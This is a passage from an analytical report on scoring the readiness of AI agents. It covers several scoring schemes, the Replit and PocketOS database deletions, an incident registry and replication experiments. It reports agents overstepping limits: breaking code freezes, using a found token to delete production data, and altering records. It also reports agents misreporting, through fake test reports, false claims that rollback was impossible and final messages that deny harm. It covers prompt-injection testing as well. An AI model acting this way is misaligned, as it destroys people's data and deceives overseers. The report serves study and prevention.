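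Naik and colleagues justify the safety gate partly with two failures discussed earlier with the refund agent: obeying a planted instruction and promising money after the refund request has timed out.

### A score of 51.25 and a final level of 2

Naik and colleagues illustrate the calculation with ten capabilities of an invented agent, labelled A to J. Eight of them count towards the score:

| Capability | Weight | Rating | Evidence credit | Weight × rating ÷ 3 × credit |
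|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| I | 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| **Total** | **16** | | | **8.20** |

The score is 100 × 8.20 / 16 = 51.25, which earns level 4. It leaves out capability H, which the assessors could not rate. Counting H as zero would raise the total weight to 17 and lower the score to 48.24, which earns level 3. Capabilities I and J are "emerging" practices, which count only if they raise the score, so only capability I is included.

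How H and J are treated does not affect the result. All the evidence for the safety capabilities comes from documentation or code, so the demonstration gate caps the agent at level 2, which is its final level. To reach level 3, the developers have to run the agent and show that its safeguards work, because better documentation alone would not lift the cap.

### What counts as a demonstration

AgentStripes sets minimum requirements for the test runs, which most of the frameworks in the earlier sections leave to the team. The tester repeats every scenario at least five times, and the agent has to pass every time:

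- **Limits on runs.** The tester creates runs that would otherwise never end, for example with a tool that always fails. The agent's own limit has to stop each of them.
- **Visible failures.** The tester injects at least ten tool errors, time-outs and malformed results. The agent has to tell the user or the calling program what was done and what was not. An entry in a log is not enough.
- **Untrusted input.** The agent faces at least twenty prompt injection cases from a published collection, and its developers must not have seen the selection. None may trigger a consequential action.
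- **Consequential actions.** The scenarios reach every tool that can take such an action, and some include planted instructions. No action may go ahead without the approval or limit that the developers say is in place.
- **Isolated code.** The assessor writes at least ten programs that try to read secrets, write files where they shouldn't or open a network connection. The agent's environment has to contain all of them.

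The refund agent doesn't run code, so the last requirement doesn't apply to it. The other four fit it well, and the shop could adopt them without calculating a level. The test of visible failures, for instance, would catch an agent that promises a refund after a time-out.

The requirements are still modest. Twenty injection cases are run five times each, and if all 100 runs are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the attackers' success rate. If the five runs of each case always gave the same result, the bound would be about 14%.

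The rating for untrusted input also has a weakness. In the version of AgentStripes that Naik and colleagues tested, an agent can earn a 2 by passing emails to the model as data, separate from the instructions. They acknowledge that this reduces prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. In the next version, an agent will earn a 2 only if its consequential actions after reading untrusted text need approval or come from a list fixed beforehand. The refund agent reads a customer's email before every refund, so the stricter rule would apply to all of them.

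### The trial on 30 projects

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agent projects, using only their code and documentation. Nobody ran the agents for these ratings, so no project could score above level 2. Fixed software tools collected the evidence, and three language-model judges rated each project from an extract of up to 90,000 characters. Almost all of the judges were Claude Sonnet 5.5.

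Of the 18 projects that received a definite level, 17 reached level 1 and one reached level 2. For the other 12, the judges had not seen a file they needed, such as the one that sets the limit on steps. AgentStripes reports a range in such cases, for example "0 to 1", because a capability the judges couldn't check may still exist.

The most common shortfalls on the safety gate were running code without isolation (16 projects) and weak control over consequential actions (15). Six of the seven projects that were frameworks or development kits for building agents failed the gate, three of them only because a safeguard they offer, such as an approval step, is off by default.

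The levels were stable when judges saw the same evidence. When a new panel rated the same extracts, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. Naik and colleagues also compared panels that had mostly seen different extracts for 22 projects, and only 11 of the levels matched, which is no better than chance by their measure. A developer who chose the files for the judges could therefore influence the level without changing the agent.

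The gate thresholds affected the results far more than the weights, the credits and the width of a level did. Lowering the required safety rating from 2 to 1 changed the levels of 13 of the 30 projects, while random changes to those other values never changed more than one. Naik and colleagues set the thresholds and all the other values by their own judgement, and revised the rules after seeing results for the same 30 projects.

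They call their levels "stripes" and write that, until a proper study exists, "any statement that more stripes mean fewer failures would be unsupported." They also list accepting an agent for deployment and predicting incidents among the uses for which they have no evidence. The study they propose would have independent testers inject faults and attack the agents without knowing the agents' levels, and would use real incident rates where companies share them. They estimate that measuring even a modest link between scores and failures with reasonable precision would require about 145 agents for each type of task.

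### The ProofAgent Index

Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai and the University of Chicago. His index combines four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 100:

- Evaluation: how the agent behaves in tests, including hostile ones.
- Context: the quality of its instructions, tool descriptions, reference material and safeguards.
- Compliance: evidence that it meets the laws and rules that apply.
- Governance: whether someone owns, approves and monitors it, and can undo its release.

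The index is the geometric mean of the four, which is the fourth root of their product:

index = (Evaluation × Context × Compliance × Governance)^(1/4)

A single low value lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. An agent with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10 has an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of 52. Bousetouane requires 65 points for "ready with caveats" and 85 for "ready".

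Hard blocks also cap the score at 64, just below the threshold for release, if, for example, the agent breaches its tool rules, fails a critical safety test or lacks mandatory compliance evidence.

### What the AUC of 0.98 measures

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations of an agent, combining two fields (finance and healthcare), three language models and two contexts. The poor context had weak instructions and safeguards, while the good one had stronger ones and evidence of governance. None of the models is current, and the strongest was Llama 4 Maverick.

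His software, ProofAgent Harness, put each configuration through 25 conversational turns designed to trap it, and he calculated the index from the results. The software then ran ten turns with different traps to decide whether the configuration passed.

| Context | Model | Index, finance | Index, healthcare | Result of the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Weak | 19.81 | 22.52 | Both failed |
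| Poor | Middle | 52.98 | 54.35 | Both failed |
| Poor | Strong | 55.44 | 56.78 | Both failed |
| Good | Weak | 69.95 | 80.00 | Both failed |
| Good | Middle | 80.00 | 90.63 | Both passed |
| Good | Strong | 90.88 | 92.17 | Both passed |

Bousetouane reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98. Eight configurations failed and four passed, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 pairs of one failure and one pass. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the failing configuration has the lower index, with a tie counted as half. A perfect index would score 1, and a random one would average 0.5.

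Thirty-one pairs are in the right order. The remaining pair consists of the two configurations at 80.00, and Bousetouane counts it as a tie, which gives 31.5 / 32 = 0.984. The dimension scores he publishes allow a more exact calculation:

- Healthcare with the weak model, which failed: (52.04 × 92 × 92 × 93)^(1/4) = 80.002
- Finance with the middle model, which passed: (96 × 72 × 75 × 79)^(1/4) = 79.997

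On these figures, the failing configuration has the higher index, and the AUC is 31 / 32, or 0.97. But all the published dimension scores except 52.04 are whole numbers, so they may have been rounded. A half-point change in one score would move the index by about 0.1, roughly 20 times the gap between the two configurations. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published figures which configuration scored higher.

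The first two columns of the table predict all 12 results without the index. A configuration failed if it had the poor context or the weak model, and otherwise it passed. Bousetouane chose both labels himself before the tests. The trial shows that the index can tell a badly set-up agent from a well set-up one, which the person who set them up already knew. This limitation matters more than the difference between 0.97 and 0.98. A harder test would use agents with similar models and instructions, because that is where a team needs help.

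The Evaluation score alone would also have separated the passing configurations from the failing ones. No failing configuration scored above 52.04 on it, and no passing one scored below 96, so it puts all 32 pairs in the right order. The trial therefore offers no evidence that adding the other three dimensions improves the prediction. Bousetouane reports an AUC of only 0.80 for Evaluation alone, but the scores in his table give an AUC of 1.

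The hard blocks made no difference either. They applied to all six configurations with the poor context, but those had already scored below 57, so the cap of 64 did not lower their scores. A block could have caught the two failing configurations with the good context and the weak model, but none applied to them. The index rated both "ready with caveats", even though their Evaluation scores were only 48 and 52.04. A minimum Evaluation score of 60 would have stopped them.

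The second test used new traps, but the same software set and scored them, and a failure there is not an incident in production.

In a larger run of 10,000 turns with the same configurations, the strong model with the poor context made an error in 49% of turns, while the middle model with the good context did so in 0.5%. These rates are for traps rather than normal work, and they come from the same software, but they suggest that the shop should improve its instructions, tool descriptions and safeguards before paying for a stronger model.

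### Three other scales

CLEAR, the older of the two schemes, comes from Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). It averages an agent's scores for cost, response time, task success, assurance (security and compliance with policy) and reliability, normally with equal weights. Mehta tested six agents on 300 office tasks and asked 15 people who lead AI deployments to rate how ready the agents were. CLEAR scores correlated with the ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.41 for task success alone.

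Mehta describes this as predicting success in production, but the 15 leads were judging test results, and nobody tracked how the agents performed in real use. The leads also said they valued reliability most, so a score that includes reliability would probably match their opinions better than one that leaves it out.

For critical uses, Mehta also requires, separately from the average, that an agent succeed eight times in a row at least 80% of the time. He calls this measure pass@8, but it is the one called pass^8 in the previous section. The best of his six agents reached 72.8%, so none would qualify, whatever its CLEAR score.

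Telukunta and colleagues' CASE index rates four layers of a deployment from 0 to 1: the individual agent, interactions between agents, human oversight and large-scale operations. The index is 0.6 times the lowest rating plus 0.4 times the average, which gives extra weight to the weakest layer. They scored 35 companies' deployments from public documents, and all 35 fell in the lowest of five bands, below 0.25. None of the companies had published evidence of controls on interactions between agents, so that layer was always rated 0.

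The formula is not the main reason for this result. Twenty-eight of the deployments had the same profile, with 0.25 on three layers and 0 on the fourth. Their CASE index is 0.075, but an ordinary average, 0.19, would also put them in the lowest band. Telukunta and colleagues also count missing evidence as a missing control, so a company that keeps its security measures private scores the same as one that has none. AgentStripes would report a range instead.

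The MLCommons ladder is closest to a series of gates. In 2025, MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, asked experts to imagine that they had to decide on the launch of an agent that could place orders or issue refunds, and to say which evaluations they would need. Its Agentic Product Maturity Ladder tests an agent on one type of task at a time, in a fixed order:

1. Capable: it can do the task.
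2. Bounded: it keeps to the tasks it is meant for.
3. Confidential, controlled and robust: it protects private information, follows the user's direction and copes with unusual cases.
4. Secure: it withstands attacks.
5. Reliable: it behaves consistently and helpfully.

An agent that does badly at one stage is "not eligible" for the next. In an invented example from MLCommons, one product scores 95% on a research benchmark but only 54% on the first stage, so nobody tests it further. This order saves effort because good benchmarks take a lot of work to build. The refund agent would face attacks only after it had shown that it can handle ordinary refunds. That is fine if the shop waits for the later stages before launching, but an agent launched after the first stage would not have been tested against dishonest customers.

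### Why gates and averages disagree about the refund agent

Suppose the shop has improved the refund agent. It now has clear documentation, full logs, a named owner and a good test suite. In 3% of its test refunds, though, it still pays before checking eligibility, and nothing in the payment system stops it. Suppose also that it scores 90 for Evaluation, 95 for Context, 90 for Compliance and 95 for Governance on the ProofAgent Index. The methods then give very different verdicts:

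| Method | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, equal weights | Loses 0.6 points out of 100 | The fault hardly shows |
| ProofAgent Index, mean only | 92.5 | Ready |
| ProofAgent Index, with a hard block for the breach | 64 | Blocked |
| AgentStripes, with control over consequential actions rated 1 | Level 1 at most | Held back whatever the score |

The CLEAR figure assumes that only policy breaches lower the assurance score. The agent then loses 3% of its assurance score, and assurance makes up a fifth of the total.

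Points from different sources are interchangeable in an average, so good documentation can make up for unchecked refunds. The geometric mean reduces this effect only when a whole dimension is low. Here, the skipped checks are one part of Evaluation, and good results elsewhere in that dimension keep it at 90. The average is a fair summary of how well the agent does overall, but good logs don't reduce the money the shop will lose to customers who learn to exploit the missing check.

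Gates have a weakness too. A single wrong rating can block a good agent or approve a bad one, whereas it would have little effect on an average. In the AgentStripes trial, nine of the projects at level 1 were there because of one shortfall. The judges also disagreed about some shortfalls. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, they reached 0.42 on whether untrusted input was poorly separated and 0.25 on whether failures were hidden. A gate therefore works best on something the shop can check precisely, such as whether the payment system rejects a refund without an eligibility check.

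A gate also hides progress, since an agent with one remaining fault can get the same result as an agent with ten. Bousetouane's software reports the score both with and without the cap, so a team can base the release on the capped score and use the uncapped one to see whether new versions are improving. *READY or Not* combines the two approaches differently, by setting a reliability target and then choosing the cheapest form of human oversight that meets it. For the refund agent, running cost would help decide how many refunds an employee reviews, but a low cost could not make up for missing the target.

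## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents (agents that write and run software) deleted two companies' live databases. Both founders published accounts within days and both suppliers responded, so there is enough detail to assess what each criterion in a readiness checklist would have changed.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where people build and publish apps by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, used it to build an app around a database of business contacts. His posts and screenshots are the main evidence for what happened, but The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

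1. On 12 July, Lemkin wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. He also praised how easily Replit lets a user "push it to production", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).
2. A few days later, he found that the agent had been producing fake data and false reports about test results.
3. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. A file of standing instructions also told the agent to change nothing without permission, as heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports.
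4. The agent got empty results from the database and, by its own account, ran the command `npm run db:push`. The live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies disappeared.
5. When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed the deletion but told him that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked.
6. On 20 July, the agent broke another code freeze.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". A language model produces such explanations after the event, and they are not a reliable record of why it ran the command.

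Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." The app had only one database for both development and live use. SaaStr admits it never expected this.

According to Fortune (2025), Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) lists the planning mode among that day's new features. By 1 August, Replit had also given the agent access to its documentation (Replit, 2025), which mattered because Replit's quick-start guide had already explained that a rollback covers database changes. Today the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't modify it, according to Replit. Changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to production when the user publishes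 the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for approval.

| Criterion | July 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live environments | Unmet | Development and live use shared one database |
| Least privilege | Unmet | The agent could delete live records |
| Approval of consequential actions | Unmet | Written instructions required permission, but no software enforced them |
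| Tested rollback | Unknown | Rollback worked, but SaaStr's account mentions no earlier test |
| Truthful reporting of failures | Unmet | The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback and had produced false test reports |

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder published his account about 30 hours after the deletion (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the company that hosted the database, replied a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend, but they agree on most of the sequence:

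1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment.
2. It ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.
3. It found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.
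5. The volume's backups disappeared with it. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

#### Which credential the agent used

The agent found a Railway token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab adds that the token was account-scoped, the broadest type Railway offers. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, but both first-hand accounts contradict this.

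Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project and environment, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A project token limits where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that allows changing domains without also allowing storage to be deleted. A token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete the database.

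#### What Railway recovered

At first, PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) therefore lists "significant data loss".

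Abdelwahab later reported that Railway, which keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, had recovered the database and all the customer's data. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. The lasting harm was the disruption and the hours of manual work, so the OECD's early entry overstates the loss. Railway now delays deletions requested by programs for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions on its website.

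| Criterion | April 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live environments | Unmet | PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could reach production from it |
| Least privilege | Unmet | The agent could read a token for the whole Railway account |
| Approval of consequential actions | Unmet | Written rules restricted destructive commands, but Railway required no confirmation |
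| Tested rollback | Unmet | PocketOS could restore only old data by itself, and the loss of the backups surprised Crane |
| Truthful reporting of failures | Unknown | The agent described the deletion when asked, but Crane doesn't say whether it did so unprompted |

### Would a checklist have prevented the deletions?

Eight of the ten entries in the two tables are "unmet" and none is "met". Even so, a checklist would have prevented either deletion only if it contained a criterion that would have stopped the deletion, and if the team would have noticed that it failed that criterion.

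In the Replit case, requiring the agent to work on a separate database, with no write access to the live one, would alone have protected the live records from any command the agent ran. Requiring approval would have been weaker protection. Lemkin might have approved the command, because its name doesn't mention deletion and he didn't know that development and live use shared a database. A truthful report about rollback would have spared him a day of worry but not prevented the deletion.

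This criterion was old, and Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* treats separate databases as standard development practice. Guidance for AI agents was less specific in July 2025. OWASP had already warned against excessive agency in its list for language-model applications, but it did not publish its agentic list until five months later. Replit had published a security checklist with 16 tips in April, but the tips named in Plushcap's *April 2025 Summaries* (2025), such as encrypting connections and checking user input, protect an app from outsiders rather than from the agent that builds it.

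Lemkin also could not have met the criterion with Replit's standard tools. In a forum thread from before the change, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user with a live app asked how to protect its data during updates. Someone replied that Replit did not directly allow separate databases. Some users set up a second database with another provider. A checklist could have led Lemkin to do the same or not to launch, but only Replit could protect users who had never seen the checklist.

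At PocketOS, it would have been enough to require that the agent couldn't read any credential capable of deleting live data. OWASP's agentic list, by then four months old, recommended short-lived credentials, which is close to this requirement. But the agent used a token that nobody had assigned to it, so a review of the permissions PocketOS had granted the agent could have missed it.

Crane also believed that the token could only manage domains, so he could have honestly answered yes if asked whether the agent had least privilege. He needed to test the agent's access instead. The search for readable credentials described earlier for the refund agent would have found the token, and trying it on an empty volume would have shown that it could do more than manage domains.

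PocketOS could have learned even more by putting dummy data and a backup on that volume, deleting it with the token and then trying to restore the data. This test would have shown, before any customer depended on the volume, that the deletion required no confirmation and also removed the backups. Railway's assurances would have been a poor substitute for the test. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion by saying that it shouldn't be possible and that the company had evaluations for it.

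### Agents that nobody released

Even a good checklist might have gone unused, because neither team had an obvious occasion to use it. PocketOS's rental software was in production, but the Cursor agent was a developer's tool working in staging. Nobody had launched the agent, so a release gate would not have applied to it.

Lemkin's case is less clear. He was aiming for "a commercial grade app", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, and called its database a production database. The Stack considers "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Masad said the agent was working in development, although the data it deleted was live. Lemkin might have run a checklist on the app before publishing it without thinking that the agent needed a release decision too.

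If an agent is in production once real data depends on what it does, both agents were in production as soon as they could write to a live database. A team can catch such cases by requiring every agent, including one on a developer's laptop, to pass the release gate before it can change live data, rather than before a launch date.

The refund agent could bypass a launch gate in the same way. Suppose a developer tests the prototype on a laptop that holds the live key to the payment system. Management still calls it a prototype, but a test run could send real money to customers. To check for this, a reviewer logs in with the agent's account, lists every key that account can read, and uses each one to request a one-cent refund on an order the shop has placed with itself. If any refund goes through, the shop has to remove the key or treat the agent as a production system.

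The result holds only until someone saves another key. PocketOS's token came from an unrelated job, and a developer could leave a similar one in a file the day after a review. The shop would need an automatic scan for new keys, or an isolated environment where the agent can't read the developer's other files.

### The problem of hindsight

Unmet criteria are easy to find once you know what went wrong, but many agents worked with the same gaps and deleted nothing. SaaStr writes that Replit apps used to rely on a single database for development and live data, so Lemkin's app was not unusual. Railway's immediate deletion also applied to other customers who used the same route.

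Suppose 10,000 apps give an agent access to their live database and five of them lose data. All five losses involve that access, but 99.95% of the apps that allow it lose nothing. Measuring how much the criterion reduces the risk would also require the loss rate among apps that meet it. Neither rate can be calculated from two well-publicised accidents, which is one reason a controlled replication of the Replit incident is useful.

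The tables have a related weakness, since the outcome was known when the criteria were marked. A fairer exercise would give assessors the records of many agents without revealing which ones had accidents. The assessors might mark as many criteria "unmet" for the agents that caused no harm as for those that did.

Such accidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for the test one, and backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These cases also came to light because something went wrong, so they don't show how often such accidents happen.

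The case for restricting an agent's database access depends less on such statistics. An agent that can't write to a database can't delete it, and a team can verify that restriction directly. The benefit of written instructions is much harder to judge from single cases. Both agents had instructions that should have stopped them, but nobody knows how many deletions similar instructions have prevented elsewhere.

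## Which missing criteria preceded harm: incident catalogues and replications

Predictive validity is how strongly meeting a criterion is associated with fewer later incidents. Measuring it requires incident rates for agents that meet the criterion and for agents that don't. A catalogue of several hundred accidents doesn't provide either rate, and neither do the two deletions at Replit and PocketOS.

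### What a list of incidents leaves out

Suppose companies run 1,000 agents, 750 of them without rollback, and 20 agents have a serious incident in one year. If 15 of those 20 lack rollback, the risk is 2% both for agents without rollback (15 of 750) and for agents with it (5 of 250). Agents without rollback account for 75% of the incidents because they make up 75% of all agents, so that figure is not evidence for requiring rollback.

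The same 20 incidents would support a different conclusion if the population were different:

| Agents without rollback | Risk without it | Risk with it | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 15/300 = 5% | 5/700 = 0.7% | Lacking rollback goes with seven times the risk |
| 750 of 1,000 | 15/750 = 2% | 5/250 = 2% | Rollback makes no difference |
| 900 of 1,000 | 15/900 = 1.7% | 5/100 = 5% | Agents with rollback have three times the risk |

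A catalogue contains only the 20 incidents, so it is compatible with every row.

A study of rollback should compare losses, because counting incidents is the wrong test here too. Rollback doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database, but it reduces the resulting damage.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports a figure like the 75%. It covers 602 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. About one in five reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. As a partial base rate, 60% of all the organisations did not report using access controls on AI models and data. The gap between 92% and 60% is mild evidence in favour of such controls. However, the study has no comparison group of organisations that avoided a breach, and a company that has just lost data through an AI system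 may decide only afterwards that its controls were inadequate.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Its compilers collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates. Each record includes a quotation from a source, and a second person checked them all.

Of the 487 records, 285 are vulnerabilities that security researchers reported or attacks they demonstrated, and only five of those involve real harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in actual use or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involve real harm.

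In 336 records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered the consequence. That share depends mainly on how many researchers' findings are in the catalogue, so it is not the chance that an agent will cause harm. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry also shows how easily such data can mislead. The share of records with realised harm rises steeply with the agent's autonomy, from 8% to 54%. Splitting the records by how they became public removes most of the pattern:

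| Autonomy | Harm in all records | Harm in real events | Harm in researchers' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Real events nearly always involve harm, at every level of autonomy, while researchers' findings almost never do. The fully autonomous group looks dangerous because more than half of its records are real events. When the compilers adjusted the full catalogue for the proportion of real events in each group, the shares of records involving harm in the four autonomy groups were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

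The 8% and the 54% don't show that requiring approval prevents accidents. Only two real events in the table involve an agent that needed approval. That may be because approval works, because few companies require it, or because nobody publicises the small failures that happen under it. The records don't show which explanation is right, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report whether any safeguard held or failed.

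The compilers accept this, writing that none of their counts "estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". Their employer sells security products for agents, so they had a commercial reason to claim more.

The registry is more useful for finding failures that existing tests leave out. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which resulted in real harm. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security benchmark, involve text planted by an attacker. If the shop tested its refund agent only on InjecAgent, it would not learn how the agent handles an honest customer with two similar orders.

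### Surveys that compare both groups

Unlike an incident catalogue, a survey can include organisations that had no incident. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, commissioned interviews with 205 infrastructure and security leaders. Among organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions, 76% reported a security incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access each task needed.

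The difference is large, but the same people described both the permissions and the incidents in the same interview. After an incident, a manager is more likely to call the permissions excessive, which would exaggerate the benefit of least privilege. An incident can also lead a company to tighten its permissions, which would hide some of the benefit.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, show why it matters whether precautions came before or after an incident. They analysed official survey data on 993 Israeli firms that knew of a government security directive. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents, partly because firms add precautions after an attack.

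To correct for this, Gandal and colleagues needed a reason for adopting precautions other than a recent attack. They used the directive, which the government had issued about two years before the period studied, as an instrumental variable, comparing firms that had fully implemented it with those that had not. The result then reversed. For the firms most at risk, adopting six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

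The correction assumes that implementing the directive affects incidents only through the precautions in the survey, but a firm that works through a directive of more than 140 pages may be more careful in other ways. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so their method gives more support for having a checklist than for any particular item on it.

### ROGUE-AI: rebuilding incidents without the blamed cause

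An experiment avoids the problem of timing, because the experimenters decide which agents face a hazard. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this with a system called ROGUE-AI, in which AI agents do most of the work:

1. Agents search for incident reports and check each one against the most detailed source available. They collected 253, corrected 76 and found two that their sources contradicted.
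2. The team keeps verified incidents in which an agent's own action caused the harm. This left 199.
3. A builder agent recreates the incident offline, with invented data and ordinary tools. It also builds a matched control, a copy that lacks only the cause named in the report.
4. A model from another vendor reviews the build.
5. The models under test run both versions, normally three times each.
6. Ordinary code inspects the files, records or payments at the end and decides whether harm occurred.

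The last step matters because agents often misreport what they did. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

In the Replit replication, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze. Running the app's tests erases the live records, because the tests and the live site share a database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models erased the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the report's explanation, although one model, GPT-5.6-luna, never erased the records in its 66 sessions.

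Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the blamed cause and in at most 1% of sessions without it. To check whether three runs were enough, the team ran 15 replications another 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. Harm recurred in every replication where it had occurred before, and no harm occurred in 600 control sessions.

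Every incident session contained a hazard that had already hurt someone or that researchers had shown to be exploitable, so the 18% to 33% harm rates do not apply to everyday tasks. If such a hazard turned up in one task in 1,000 and the agent fell for it a quarter of the time, the agent would cause harm once in 4,000 tasks. The replications show how often agents fall for these hazards, but a company still has to find out how often its agent will encounter them.

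Harm varied far more with the setting than with the model. Differences between replications account for 75% of the variation, and differences between models for 2%. This favours criteria that change what the agent can access over criteria about which model it uses.

The rebuilt settings are not exact copies. When GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the overall harm rate was similar, but the two versions gave the same result on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. In seven replications, the control also differed from the incident version in ways other than the hazard. The overall contrast between 18–33% and 1% is therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

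### Most of the real harm had no attacker

Of the 199 eligible incidents, 72 caused harm in actual use, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. Only two were prompt injection. In contrast, all but one of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data security, collects 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without an attacker.

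Published incidents may underrepresent attacks, because a company notices a deleted database at once but may never notice a copied one. The labels are also uncertain, because language models assigned them. An author read 30 random incidents and agreed with the labels for attacker and cause in all of them. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents and matched the original label for attacker in 66 and for cause in 55. With that much error, most incidents would still have no attacker, but the exact ranking of causes might change.

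The two most common causes of real harm were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21), where the agent took a serious step that a company would normally make an employee confirm. Harm rates in the replications differed by cause. The last column describes how the refund agent might fail in the same way.

| Cause | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model | Refund agent |
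|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered component | 49–73% | A third-party currency tool copies customers' orders to its maker |
| Unchecked authority | 29–44% | It pays an unusual claim that an employee would have queried |
| Goal overreach | 21–45% | It edits an order's date so that the refund goes through |
| Wrong target | 17–21% | It refunds the wrong one of two similar orders |
| Disregard of an instruction | 0–30% | It pays after the shop has suspended refunds |
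| Untrusted instruction, such as prompt injection | 0–28% | It obeys an email that claims a manager's approval |

Malicious components caused the most harm because the user had asked the agent to install them, and some did damage as soon as the agent called them. Prompt injection, which comes first in both of OWASP's lists, caused less. Planted instructions never led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to cause harm in 138 sessions, but it caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions with planted instructions and 29% of sessions without an attacker.

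Thirty of the 199 eligible incidents happened in vendors' test environments before any release, so checking criteria only at launch would have been too late to prevent them.

### Failed replications and newer models

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications. That figure combines several outcomes:

- In 57 replications, at least one of the five main models caused harm in the main runs. The difference from the control was statistically clear in 32 of these and only suggestive in 23. The other two had no control.
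- In 23, or 21% of the total, only older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, repeated the mistake. One of these was a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000.
- In 16, the harm appeared only after the team had revised the replication, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product.
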